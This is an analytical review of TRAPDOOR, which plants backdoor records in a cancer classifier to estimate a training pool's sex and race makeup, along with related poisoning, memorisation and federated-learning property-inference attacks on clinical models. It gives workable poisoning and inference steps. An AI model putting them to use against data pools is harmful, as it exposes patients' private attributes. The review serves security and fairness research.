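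Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found a similar effect in images of handwritten digits. They planted images from rare classes, labelled as the most common class, which made up 0.3% of the training set. With faint triggers, all nine types of backdoor they tested worked more often when the common class was 200 times as large as each of the others than when all classes were the same size. For the type that Gu and colleagues introduced, the success rate rose from 14% to 22%. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but TRAPDOOR has to detect much smaller differences, such as between training sets with 65% and 70% men.

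### Tumour types as a code for sex

The cloud's classifier predicts tumour types and has no "male" or "female" output for a backdoor to change, so Sarkar and Maniatakos use two of the tumour types to encode sex. They add an attribute trigger to records of patients whose sex they know, then label the men's records "liver cancer" and the women's "ovarian cancer", regardless of the patients' actual tumours. After training, a man's lung-cancer record should still produce "lung cancer" without the trigger, but "liver cancer" with it. To encode race, they use "lung cancer" for white patients and "cervical cancer" for everyone else.

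An ordinary backdoor trigger determines the model's output by itself. The attribute trigger instead makes the model perform a different prediction task, using the patient's other genes. Sarkar and Maniatakos knew of no earlier backdoor that combined a trigger with genuine features in this way.

Logistic regression may not be able to do this. Cinà and colleagues explain that a linear model cannot associate one trigger with two different classes, so they gave each class its own trigger. Their linear models distinguished only two classes, and the backdoor had to make the model mistake each for the other. A single trigger could not do both because it changes every record's score by the same amount in the same direction.

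With eleven classes, the trigger can avoid the problem by raising the scores for both code labels at once. Suppose it adds 6 to the scores for liver and ovarian cancer, and consider two hypothetical patients with lung cancer.

| Patient and record | Lung | Liver | Ovarian | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, no trigger | 5 | 1 | −2 | Lung cancer |
| Man, attribute trigger | 5 | 7 | 4 | Liver cancer |
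| Woman, no trigger | 5 | −1 | 1 | Lung cancer |
| Woman, attribute trigger | 5 | 5 | 7 | Ovarian cancer |

The gap between the liver and ovarian scores is 3 for the man and −2 for the woman, with or without the trigger. The weights that separate liver tumours from ovarian tumours in ordinary records therefore also have to separate men from women in records with the trigger. The same weights can do both more easily if the code labels are already linked to sex, as ovarian cancer is. This probably explains why Sarkar and Maniatakos got poor results with randomly chosen labels and had to pick tumour types that were common in the group they wanted to encode.

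A trigger in one gene was also too weak, because the model mostly kept predicting the real tumour type. TRAPDOOR then used ten genes, all set to the same value. With this trigger in the records, the model could predict sex about as well as a separate model trained only for that purpose, while its tumour predictions stayed within the permitted margin. According to the paper, the method can encode at most k − 1 attributes with k tumour types. That would leave one label for another backdoor.

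### The second trigger

The attribute trigger makes the model report one patient's sex, but the collaborator wants to know the share of men in the pool. For this, Sarkar and Maniatakos add a second trigger, in a single gene, to some of the records that already have the attribute trigger. They label these records with another tumour type, such as lung cancer. The training data then contain four kinds of record:

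| Record | Label |
|---|---|
| No trigger | The patient's real tumour type |
| Man, attribute trigger only | Liver cancer |
| Woman, attribute trigger only | Ovarian cancer |
| Both triggers | Lung cancer |

Backdoor accuracy is now the share of test records with both triggers that the model labels "lung cancer". The collaborator can vary the number of planted records with both triggers and plot a curve, as in the earlier experiment, where sex was the classifier's real output. Sarkar and Maniatakos call the arrangement double backdooring.

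How directly the curve reflects the pool depends on who inserts the attribute trigger. If the cloud adds the trigger to a random sample of the pool, the two encoded labels appear in proportion to the pool's men and women. If the collaborator adds it only to its own records, no training label gives the sex of anyone else's patients. Those patients can affect the curve only indirectly. For instance, a pool with fewer women has fewer ovarian tumours, which probably makes it easier for the second trigger to override the label "ovarian cancer".

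### Reading the share from the curve

To interpret a curve, the collaborator needs reference curves of backdoor accuracy for datasets of known composition, which serve the same purpose as the shadow models in earlier attacks. The collaborator takes its own cancer records and removes patients until, say, 80% of the rest are men. It then plants records with both triggers, trains its own models at several levels of poisoning and plots the backdoor accuracy. It repeats this for 75%, 70% and so on down to 50%. Because training results vary between runs, Sarkar and Maniatakos averaged the curves from ten datasets for each percentage of men.

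The collaborator then compares the cloud's curve with each reference curve by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences in backdoor accuracy at each level of poisoning. Suppose the cloud's model has backdoor accuracies of 62%, 80% and 90% at three levels of poisoning. If the reference curve for 70% men has values of 60%, 79% and 91%, the differences are 2, 1 and −1, and the mean squared error is 2. If the curve for 50% men has values of 45%, 70% and 85%, the error is 138. The collaborator would conclude that about 70% of the cloud's patients are men and, since that is above 55%, that the dataset is biased.

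As with shadow models, other differences between the two datasets can distort the estimate. For example, a larger dataset can also raise backdoor accuracy. Sarkar and Maniatakos acknowledge that the collaborator needs enough of its own data, drawn from the same distribution as the cloud's.

### Secrets stored in random inputs

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017), published four years before TRAPDOOR, also used a model's ordinary outputs to encode information, but in a different way. The attacker supplies the software that a data owner uses to train a model. The attacker cannot watch the training or communicate with the software while it runs, but can query the finished model and see the labels it returns.

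The malicious software adds artificial inputs to the training data, such as images that are black except for one random pixel. It labels them to encode a secret about the real data. In a classifier with two classes, one label stands for 0 and the other for 1, so each artificial input stores one bit. A model with enough capacity memorizes these inputs and still learns its intended task. The attacker later submits the same inputs and reads the secret from the labels the model returns.

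In one experiment, Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognizable photographs from the training set of a classifier that predicted whether a face was male or female. They stored the brightness of each photograph's 2,500 pixels at four bits per pixel, which took 10,000 artificial inputs per photograph. The 170,000 artificial inputs outnumbered the real training images by three to one, yet the classifier's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Logistic regression could also memorize secrets when the data had many features. From a model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic, the researchers recovered the first 100 words of 26 posts almost perfectly.

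The same technique could leak a dataset's composition much more precisely than TRAPDOOR does. Malicious software could calculate the share of women in the cancer dataset and encode it in the labels of artificial records. With eleven tumour types, each record can store three bits, so three records can distinguish 512 values, enough to give the share to within about a fifth of a percentage point. The software might need to add copies of these records to make sure the model memorizes them. Song and colleagues did not test this, but they expected their methods to work even better for small facts about a dataset than for whole images.

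This precision requires much more access. Song and colleagues' software reads every record before it writes the secret, and it can report the share of women only if the records include sex or something that reveals it. TRAPDOOR's collaborator never sees the other contributors' records, so it has to infer the share from how the model learns. This requires reference curves and gives only an estimate.

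The earlier method's software generates its random inputs by a fixed rule, so the attacker can regenerate them by running the same rule. Sarkar and Maniatakos are therefore wrong to object that someone must send the inputs to the attacker. A better argument for TRAPDOOR is that its planted records are real patients' records with a few altered values, so a contributor could submit them without controlling the training software.

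## How well did TRAPDOOR work on cancer data?

Sarkar and Maniatakos report that TRAPDOOR detected dataset bias with 100% accuracy and estimated a group's share of the data with a small error. The accuracy figure comes from 14 test cases, only two of which were balanced. The share estimates were fairly good for sex but poor for race.

### The patients and the classifier

The data came from the 2020 round of iDASH, an annual competition in secure genome analysis, in which entrants had to predict tumour types from encrypted genetic data. The organisers used The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data, and released records from 2,713 patients for training. Hong, Park and colleagues, who shared first place, list 638 patients with lung cancer and between 149 and 258 with each of the other ten types (*Secure tumor classification by shallow neural network using homomorphic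 encryption*, 2022).

The competition files left out sex and race, but each record had an identity number, so Sarkar and Maniatakos looked the patients up in TCGA's online portal. They then split the patients at random: about 1,630 (60%) represented the cloud's dataset, and about 1,085 represented the collaborator's.

Their logistic regression predicted the tumour type correctly for about 81% of test patients. Always answering "lung cancer" would have been right about 24% of the time. Other models did only slightly better with the competition data. Hong and colleagues reached 85% with a small neural network. *Privacy-preserving cancer type prediction with homomorphic encryption* (Sarkar, Chielle and colleagues, 2023), a later study that also involved Maniatakos, reached 83.6% with logistic regression. It held back only 20% of the patients for testing.

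The basic backdoor worked too. Each of seven genes worked alone as a trigger that met Sarkar and Maniatakos's requirements for backdoor and ordinary accuracy. None of the seven appears in COSMIC, a catalogue of genes with known links to cancer.

### Fourteen test cases

To test whether TRAPDOOR could detect bias, the researchers made smaller datasets in which the share of men ranged from 50% to 80% in steps of five percentage points, and did the same for white patients. For each of the 14 combinations of attribute and share, they averaged the cloud's curve over ten runs, as they had done for the reference curves, and called the dataset biased if the estimated share was 55% or more.

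TRAPDOOR flagged all 12 datasets with a true share of at least 55% and cleared both with a true share of 50%. For sex, three of the seven estimates were exact and the other four were off by 5 to 10 percentage points. For race, the errors were as large as 15 points.

Someone who knew only that the true share was between 50% and 80% could guess 65% every time and never be wrong by more than 15 points. The worst race estimate was no better than that. The sex estimates do contain information, since their average error was at most 5.7 points, compared with 8.6 for always guessing 65%.

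Errors this large can coexist with perfect detection because many of the datasets were far from the cut-off.

| True share | Verdict | Error that would have changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced | 5 points or more too high |
| 55% | Biased | Any underestimate |
| 60% | Biased | More than 5 points too low |
| 65% | Biased | More than 10 points too low |
| 70% | Biased | More than 15 points too low |
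| 75% | Biased | More than 20 points too low |
| 80% | Biased | More than 25 points too low |

Six of the 14 cases were easy because they were at 70% or above, where no error of the reported size could have produced a wrong verdict. The cases near the cut-off are more informative because the method had less room for error there.

The race results near the cut-off are a little surprising. Sarkar and Maniatakos say that the cloud's race curves were lower than the reference curves. Backdoor accuracy rises with the majority's share, so a curve that is too low should resemble one from a more balanced dataset and lead the method to underestimate the white share. The method evidently did not underestimate it at 55%, where any underestimate would have caused it to miss the bias.

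The same downward shift would have made it easy to identify the balanced race dataset as balanced. The reference curve for 50% was the lowest, so a curve below all of the reference curves would still have matched it best.

### Too few balanced datasets

A detector that called every dataset biased would have been right in 12 of the 14 cases, or 86%. TRAPDOOR did better only on the two balanced datasets, one for sex and one for race. With only two, a method that wrongly called half of all balanced datasets biased would still classify both correctly a quarter of the time.

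TRAPDOOR may falsely flag balanced datasets as biased. Its reference curves start at 50% and rise in steps of 5 points, so any error on a balanced dataset is an overestimate of at least 5 points, which is enough to call it biased. Four of the seven sex estimates were wrong by at least 5 points. If the error rate were the same for balanced datasets, TRAPDOOR would flag more than half of them. Balanced datasets may be easier to estimate, but two cases are too few to establish that.

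The averaging probably also makes the method look better than it is. Sarkar and Maniatakos give one verdict for each share, based on averaged curves for both the cloud and the collaborator, and do not report how often a single run gave the right verdict. A collaborator who could do only one run at each level of poisoning would have a noisier curve to interpret.

They also did not test any dataset in which men or white patients were the minority. A pool that is 70% female would be biased by their definition, but none of their reference curves would have fit it.

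### What else changed with the share of men

The researchers raised the share of men by removing women, which also made the dataset smaller. Starting from equal numbers, they would have to remove three quarters of the women to reach 80% men, shrinking the dataset by 37.5%. The reference datasets shrank in the same way, so two curves might match partly because both datasets had lost a similar fraction of their patients. A real cloud dataset with 80% men could be any size.

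It is unclear how much this matters, or in which direction. Sarkar and Maniatakos say that backdoor accuracy was higher for the cloud because it had more data. That suggests removing patients lowers the curve, which would have hidden part of the effect they were looking for. But the cloud's race curves were lower than the reference curves, despite the extra data. The researchers could have settled the question by removing some men too, to create datasets of equal size but different composition.

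The choice of codes is a more serious problem. "Ovarian cancer" was the code for "female", so removing women also removes ovarian cancers, and that alone could change the curve. By Hong and colleagues' counts, 519 of the 2,713 patients had cancer of the cervix, womb or ovary. If half the patients were men and the researchers removed three quarters of the women at random, these cancers would fall from 19% of the records to about 8%, and ovarian cancers from 151 to about 38.

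Sarkar and Maniatakos stress that finding a bias in a hidden attribute is different from finding that some labels are rare, but in this experiment the two occurred together. Anyone who knew how many patients had each tumour type could have noticed that women were missing without planting any records, and the collaborator already needs those counts to plot its curve. A cleaner test would keep the number of patients with each tumour type fixed and vary the share of women within types that both sexes get, such as lung and colon cancer.

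The researchers say they encoded each group with the tumour type that had the most patients from that group. This cannot be the whole explanation, because 219 women had cancer of the womb, more than had ovarian cancer. The researchers also say the codes they list predicted the attribute most accurately, so they may have tried several. A collaborator could test codes on its own patients in the same way, but the best codes for one dataset may not be the best for another.

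### Race and missing records

For race, Sarkar and Maniatakos describe raising the white share by removing patients whose race was "not reported", which doesn't change the ratios among the remaining groups. They ran out of such patients at 80% white, with four white patients for every patient of another recorded race. If they removed nobody else, the ratio was also four to one in the dataset that was 50% white. The two datasets would then differ in how completely hospitals had recorded race, and a method that told them apart would be detecting missing race data.

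But they must also have done something else, because removing patients of unreported race can only increase the white share. It could not produce a 50% white dataset from the original, which they conclude was already mostly white. Perhaps they removed white patients to reach the lower shares. Confusingly, they also state in their appendix that they dropped every record without the attribute of interest, which would have left no patients of unreported race to remove.

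The codes may also have made race harder to estimate. "Lung cancer" stood for white patients and "cervical cancer" for everyone else, so the model had to label the records of Black and Asian men with a cancer that only women get. Sarkar and Maniatakos instead point to the number of categories in the data, which was six for race but only two for sex. They left attributes with more than two values to future work.

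Their conclusion that the original competition data favoured white patients is very plausible, but they could have reached it without a backdoor by counting the patients of each race, which they had already looked up. Spratt, Chan and colleagues had done such a count for ten cancer types in TCGA in *Racial/ethnic disparities in genomic sequencing*. According to Medical Xpress (2016), 4,389 of their 5,729 samples, or 77%, came from white patients.

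Whether this counts as bias depends on what the sample is compared with. More than 55% of Americans are white, so a sample that matched the US population would fail TRAPDOOR's test. The percentage of white patients also doesn't show which other groups are underrepresented. In Spratt and colleagues' count, Black patients made up about 12% of the samples, matching their share of the population, while Hispanic patients made up 3% of the samples and 16% of the population.

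### A collaborator with unusually good data

The researchers split one dataset at random, so the collaborator's patients resembled the cloud's except in the composition the researchers deliberately changed. The collaborator also had two thirds as many patients as the cloud. A hospital that contributed a tenth of the 2,713 records would have about 270 patients, including perhaps 15 with ovarian cancer, and would have to remove some of them to make its reference datasets.

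Sarkar and Maniatakos acknowledged both problems and hoped to find ways to work with less data and compare curves across datasets. In later work on encrypted prediction, Sarkar and colleagues also say that healthcare models are difficult to move between datasets.

Nobody has measured how quickly TRAPDOOR gets worse as the two datasets diverge. In the race results, the cloud's curves were lower than the reference curves even though both sets of patients came from the same random split. The gap could easily be larger between two hospitals with different patients and sequencing methods.

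### How other researchers have treated the study

*SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI*, by Chang, Liu and colleagues, reviews 101 articles on attacks and defences and sorts attacks by whether they threaten a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. It lists TRAPDOOR under integrity, as the only backdoor attack for genomic and other molecular data. This fits TRAPDOOR's technique but not its purpose, which is to reveal something about the training data. The confidentiality category covers membership inference and two ways of reconstructing data, but not property inference.

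The survey is also inconsistent about who would use the method. In their discussion of genomic data, Chang and colleagues describe a benevolent collaborator who wants to identify bias. Elsewhere they cite the same study when explaining how cybercriminals could poison training data to disrupt a medical service.

Experiments by Chang and colleagues provide some indirect support for TRAPDOOR, because they show that medical models can learn backdoors and that the amount of poisoning matters. They planted a backdoor in a logistic regression that predicted which intensive-care patients would die, and backdoor accuracy reached 94% with only 1% of the training records poisoned. In a neural network that classified heart recordings, a short trigger never worked at 1% poisoning but worked 98% of the time at 5%. Chang and colleagues did not vary the mix of patients, so they did not test whether backdoor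 accuracy reveals that mix.

No one seems to have independently replicated TRAPDOOR or tested it on a second dataset. In the 2023 conference version, Sarkar and Maniatakos again test for bias in sex and race. A replication would be fairly easy, because the models are small and Sarkar and colleagues have put the competition data in a public repository.

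## Can poisoning also reveal bias in the labels?

TRAPDOOR does not detect label bias, such as missed diagnoses in one group. It uses tumour labels only as codes for sex and race, and Sarkar and Maniatakos never test whether the patients' real labels are right.

Label bias can still partly leak. An attacker can learn how often a label occurs in a group from the model's predictions, without planting any records. Planting records also lets the attacker learn the group's size. But no query can show whether a low rate of sepsis labels among women reflects fewer cases or missed diagnoses.

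*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 systematic review, categorized the instances of bias reported in studies of diagnostic AI. Problems with labels and annotation made up 19%, half the share for unrepresentative data. Label bias may be underreported, because counting patients is not enough to detect it.

### Health costs as a stand-in for need

Health systems in the United States use commercial algorithms to pick out patients who need extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one that predicted patients' health costs and treated high costs as a sign of high need. Because of unequal access to care, less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would raise Black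 patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The mistake was to use cost as a label for need. The cost figures could be accurate, and the algorithm could predict them well. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would therefore have cleared the model. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had other evidence of how ill the patients were, such as signs of uncontrolled disease.

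In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examined the case with a measure called AEquity. The researchers used a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels. They report that a sample of this size, 3% of the available data, is enough to find the least biased label. However, the method requires pat
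ient records with several candidate labels, which someone who can only query a model does not have.

### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

The source of bias is harder to identify in models that read chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three public datasets, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in all. They measured how often a classifier labeled a sick patient "no finding", meaning it detected no disease.

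In two of the datasets and in the combined data, this happened most often to women and younger patients. One dataset also recorded race and insurance, and in that dataset the classifier missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and in patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. In the third dataset, it happened most often to men and patients over 80, but the estimate for patients over 80 was based on only 37 test images.

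The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the classifiers were calling these patients healthy too readily, not just making more errors on them. A model that had learned from missed diagnoses would be expected to do this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that their labels come from clinical records and may already contain the bias. The software that extracted labels from radiologists' reports could have added more, since nobody had compared its accuracy across groups. The researchers showed that the predictions were biased, but could only suspect the labels because they did not check them against better ones.

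Later evidence is mixed. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without disease labels. On 666 test images, the model's rate of missed disease differed more between groups than that of three radiologists. On a Spanish dataset, the gap between women and men was above five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, reaching 24.1 points for multiple nodules. Training without disease labels evidently does not remove the problem, although the written reports may contain the same missed diagnoses.

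*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about equally often for every patient group, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of its model's bias. Similar rates of disagreement are fairly weak evidence against label bias, because radiologists who all overlook the same disease in women will agree with each other.

Rare diseases may have too few cases to measure a gap. One of the test sets in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) has 1,500 images but only 56 positive labels for its five rarest findings, including three for one of them. One more miss would raise the miss rate for that finding by 33 percentage points.

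### How label bias gets into a model

A classifier trained on missed diagnoses learns to repeat them, so its outputs reveal something about the labels. Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, describe this as one of three sources of leakage, the one that concerns the relation between features and labels, written E[Y|X]. For a yes-or-no label, E[Y|X] is the probability of "yes" for patients with given measurements. If two candidate datasets differ in this relation, a perfectly fitted model leaks the most, because it reproduces the relation exactly.

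The other two sources are imperfections in the model. Its design may rest on assumptions that don't suit the data, or it may have too few training records. Either can leak the share of women even when the relation between features and labels is the same in both datasets, a case in which a perfect model would leak nothing.

Hartmann and colleagues tested their analysis on artificial data with small neural networks. They made two rules for computing a label from four features, and attacks succeeded more often when the rules differed more. When the difference was fixed, networks that fitted their training data better were easier to attack. None of the data had deliberately wrong labels, but missed diagnoses would also change how labels depend on measurements, since the same measurements would be labeled "sepsis" less often.

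The analysis also helps explain why poisoning works. Planting records of women labelled "sepsis" makes the relation between patients' features and the label depend on the share of women in the training data. The predictions of a model that learns this relation well therefore reveal that share, which they would not otherwise do.

Label bias in one group shows up in a model's predictions for that group only if the model can distinguish its members from other patients. Suppose that 60% of both women and men with a certain X-ray pattern are ill, but a quarter of the ill women are labelled "healthy", so only 45% of the women with the pattern are labelled "ill". A model that can distinguish women from men will predict "healthy" for these women and "ill" for the men. If the model cannot distinguish them and half the patients with the pattern are women, it gives all of these patients a 52.5% probability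 of being ill and predicts "ill".

Jones and Glocker (2025) report an experiment of this kind on real medical images in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. For eleven combinations of dataset and patient group, they changed the labels of 25% of the ill patients in one group to "healthy", then tested the trained models on correct labels. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell significantly only where a separate classifier could identify the group with a score of at least 0.9, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers identifying patients' sex scored at least 0.98 on chest X-rays but only 0.64 on images of the back of the eye.

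A model may also detect groups that doctors cannot. A simple classifier could identify Black patients from the internal features of the model that Yang and colleagues tested, with a score of 0.78 on the same scale, while three radiologists did only slightly better than guessing.

### Telling a small group from a skewed one

The sepsis pool has a column for sex, so the model can distinguish women's records directly. An idealised model can show what planted records add. It uses only this column, and its probabilities match the label frequencies in its training data. None of the studies gives the formula below, but it follows from counting the records.

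As before, t is the share of women among the genuine records, p is the poisoning rate, and π is the fraction of the genuine women with the usual label, "no sepsis". The hospital plants records of women with the label "sepsis". In a training set of n records, there are

- (1 − p)tπn genuine women labelled "no sepsis",
- (1 − p)t(1 − π)n genuine women labelled "sepsis", and
- pn planted women labelled "sepsis".

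Dividing the number of "sepsis" labels by the number of "no sepsis" labels gives

odds of "sepsis" = (1 − π)/π + p / ((1 − p)tπ).

The first term does not depend on poisoning. Anyone who can see an unpoisoned model's probabilities can work out how often women have each label. The second term grows as the hospital plants more records, and it grows faster if there are fewer women.

A single reading from a poisoned model mixes the two terms. The table shows the odds for two different pools.

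| Poisoning rate | 20% women, 90% of them "no sepsis" | 37% women, 88% of them "no sepsis" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.136 |
| 1% | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 5% | 0.404 | 0.298 |

At 1% poisoning, the model gives women a 14% probability of sepsis in both cases, so the hospital cannot tell the pools apart. At 5%, the odds are about 0.40 and 0.30, because the planted records have more effect on the smaller group.

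The odds plotted against p/(1 − p) form a straight line, so readings at two poisoning rates are enough to find both unknowns. The line's intercept, a, gives π = 1/(1 + a), and its slope, b, gives t = (1 + a)/b. For the first pool, a is 0.111 and b is 5.56, so π is 90% and t is 20%. The hospital needs the company to train the model twice, with a different number of planted records each time. A company that retrains its model regularly might do so anyway, but the pool could change between trainings.

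If the software shows only predicted labels, even many readings cannot separate the share of women in the pool from the rate of "no sepsis" labels among them in this idealised model. The prediction for women switches to "sepsis" when the planted records outnumber the surplus of "no sepsis" labels among the genuine women, so an attacker learns only the size of that surplus. The surplus is 16% of the genuine records if women make up 20% of the pool and 90% of them are labelled "no sepsis", but also if women make up 32% and 75% of them have that label.

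Chaudhari and colleagues' theorem for SNAP adds another term, which is small when the clean model is confident of the usual label. For the first pool, the term is about 0.006 at 1% poisoning, and a hospital that used the theorem to interpret its two readings would estimate 22% women instead of 20%.

Real models will fit the formula less closely. Regularization can turn the straight line into a curve, and chance differences between training runs could easily hide a gap as small as that between 0.111 and 0.136. No one seems to have published an attempt to recover both a group's size and its label rate from a clinical model in this way.

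### Wrong labels or real differences?

Suppose the hospital succeeds and learns that 12% of the women in the pool have the label "sepsis", compared with 16% of the men. Perhaps 12% of the women really had sepsis, or perhaps 16% did and doctors missed a quarter of the cases. If the records are the same either way, the model will be too, apart from random variation in training. The hospital therefore cannot distinguish the two cases by querying the model, even if it plants records.

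Jones and Glocker argue more generally that, for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the data equally well. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) distinguishes two such explanations for unequal label rates. The disease may be more common in one group (prevalence disparity), or doctors or software may label the groups by different criteria (annotation disparity). An attacker who sees only the model has to assume one or the other.

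Equal label rates would not show that the labels are unbiased either. If women in the pool really had sepsis more often than men, a label rate of 16% for both would hide missed diagnoses in women.

The company may not be able to find the answer by testing its model on held-out records, because those labels come from the same doctors. A model that repeats the doctors' missed diagnoses will score well on those records. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) accounted for this problem in a simulation with mammograms. The researchers gave the wrong label to 30% of the patients with dense breast tissue in one subgroup. They then set the model's decision threshold once with correct labels and once with the biased ones, since a real hospital might have only biased labels.

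Deciding between the explanations requires evidence from outside the pool's labels, like the signs of uncontrolled disease in the cost case. The curious hospital could ask specialists to review its own patients' charts and compare their diagnoses with the model's predictions. If the model predicts an average sepsis risk of 12% for the hospital's female patients and the specialists find sepsis in 16% of them, the model underestimates their risk. That would be useful to know whatever the cause, but the comparison wouldn't identify the cause. The other nine hospitals may have missed cases, or their female patients may have had less sepsis, and the curious hospital would need to review those patients' charts to find out which.

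## Who could carry out such an attack on a clinical model?

The curious hospital is well placed to attack because it can add records to the training pool, build shadow models from its own patients' data and query the finished model. Other parties involved in a clinical model have only some of these advantages, but a few have easier ways to learn the same facts.

| Attacker | What it controls | What else it needs |
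|---|---|---|
| Contributing hospital | Its own records in the pool | Data on similar patients, and queries to the finished model |
| Participant in federated learning | Its own records and the updates it sends | Data on similar patients |
| Firm that trains the model | The training, and usually the whole pool | Nothing, if the records show the property |
| Supplier of training code | What the software does with the records | The finished model's weights or outputs |
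| Supplier of a pre-trained model | The weights that training starts from | Examples with the property, and access to the adapted model |
| Outsider | Only its queries | Data on similar patients, unless the model generates text or records |

### A hospital or one of its employees

The attacker could be a single employee. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi and colleagues, 2026) points out that radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators can all alter training data during their normal work. To learn anything about the other hospitals, the employee would also need to query the finished model and have enough patient data to interpret its outputs.

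Planted health records can look ordinary. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used a pattern of missing values as the trigger. They trained models on MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records, to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Each record had 17 measurements for each hour, or 816 cells, and on average 57% were empty.

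Standard software fills an empty cell with the patient's last value or a default, and gives the model a "mask" that marks which cells contain real measurements. Joe and colleagues used a particular mask as the trigger, which an attacker can produce just by deleting some values and filling in others. They generated the mask with a neural network trained on the masks of genuine records, so that it would look natural.

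The researchers replaced up to 5% of the training records with poisoned ones. In the simplest of their four models, poisoning 0.4% was enough for 98% of test records with the trigger to receive the chosen label. An earlier method, which changed the measurements, had needed 3%. Performance on ordinary records barely changed in most cases. It fell at 5% poisoning when the attack relabelled dying patients as survivors, because only 13.5% of the original training records were deaths.

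Joe and colleagues also aimed the backdoor at patients who weighed more than 80 kg. They planted training records containing the trigger for both heavier and lighter patients, but gave false labels only to the heavier patients' records. The backdoor then affected heavier patients much more than lighter ones. This resembles TRAPDOOR's attribute trigger, because the output depends on both the trigger and the patient's other features.

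However, they aimed to change predictions and did not test whether the backdoor's success depended on how many heavier patients were in the data. Poisoning 5% of the records worked no better than poisoning 2%, so anyone estimating a group's share this way would have to use lower rates, where success still rises with the poisoning rate. The trigger also fails if the model does not use the mask.

### Are a few hundred planted records enough?

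According to Abtahi and colleagues, 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model, however large its training set. They base this on a review of 41 security studies, in which typically at least 60% of inputs with the trigger produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. The claim is about attacks that cause wrong outputs and does not carry over to estimating a group's share of the training data. The review gives only limited coverage to privacy attacks.

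Suppose the sepsis pool grows to a million patients, 10% of the genuine records of women are labelled "sepsis", and the hospital plants 250 more records of women with that label. A well-fitted model that uses only sex would then give women a 10.07% probability of sepsis if 300,000 of the patients are women, and 10.03% if 700,000 are. Chance differences between training runs would easily hide that gap.

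The same number of records could reveal whether the pool contains a small group. Suppose the hospital plants 250 records of patients with a rare disease, all labelled "sepsis". If nobody else in the pool has the disease, the model will predict sepsis for such patients almost every time. If 500 genuine patients have it and 10% of them are labelled "sepsis", the predicted probability is only 40%. The effect depends on the number of planted records relative to genuine members of the group, not relative to the whole pool.

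TRAPDOOR would reveal nothing about the other hospitals' patients if the success of its backdoor depended only on the number of planted records.

The claim is also less certain for medicine than it sounds, because most of the evidence comes from laboratory benchmarks. For image models, the review relies on Gu and colleagues, who worked with handwritten digits and street signs. The idea that the required number of poisoned samples stays nearly constant comes mainly from a 2025 study of language models by Souly and colleagues. The review's eight clinical scenarios, such as 250 to 300 doctored images that make a radiology model miss pneumonia in certain groups, are hypothetical. The review describes them as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and its estimates of detection time are expert judgement.

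### A participant in federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Each hospital starts with the same model, trains it on its own patients' records and sends the resulting change in the weights, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends the new model back for another round. *Where Physics Meets Privacy* (2026) cites an early demonstration by Sheller and colleagues, in which a model trained across ten institutions reached 99% of the quality of a model trained on their pooled data.

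In federated learning, the records stay at each hospital, but a curious participant has better access to the model than a hospital that contributes to a pool. It receives the full model after every round, so it has repeated white-box access. It can also subtract its own contribution to work out the combined contribution of the others. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size take part, and in one round the shared model's weight for some feature rises by 0.03, while the curious hospital's own update was an increase of 0.12. The ten updates must add up to 0.30, so the other nine add up to 0.18, an average of 0.02 each.

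*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) describes an attack by Melis and colleagues in which a participant calculates updates from batches of its own records, some with the property and some without. The participant trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart, then applies it to the updates it observes. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) adds that averaging the classifier's probabilities over many batches extends the result to a whole dataset.

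That works best when each update reflects only a few records. An update based on thousands of patients will almost always draw on some women's records, so knowing that women are present reveals little. Knowing that a rare diagnosis is present could reveal much more.

In the active version of Melis and colleagues' attack, the attacking participant trains its copy of the model to predict the property as well as the intended label. This pushes the shared model towards treating records with and without the property differently, so the other hospitals' updates reveal more about the property. According to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), both the passive and active versions require only what an ordinary participant knows.

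*Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a poisoning attack in which a participant plants mislabelled records to distort the shared model's predictions for people with a given property, and tries to learn whether and when such people appear in the training data. If another hospital has many of these patients, its next update will have to correct the distortion. The participant can repeat this each round, whereas a hospital that contributes to a pooled dataset has to wait for the company to retrain.

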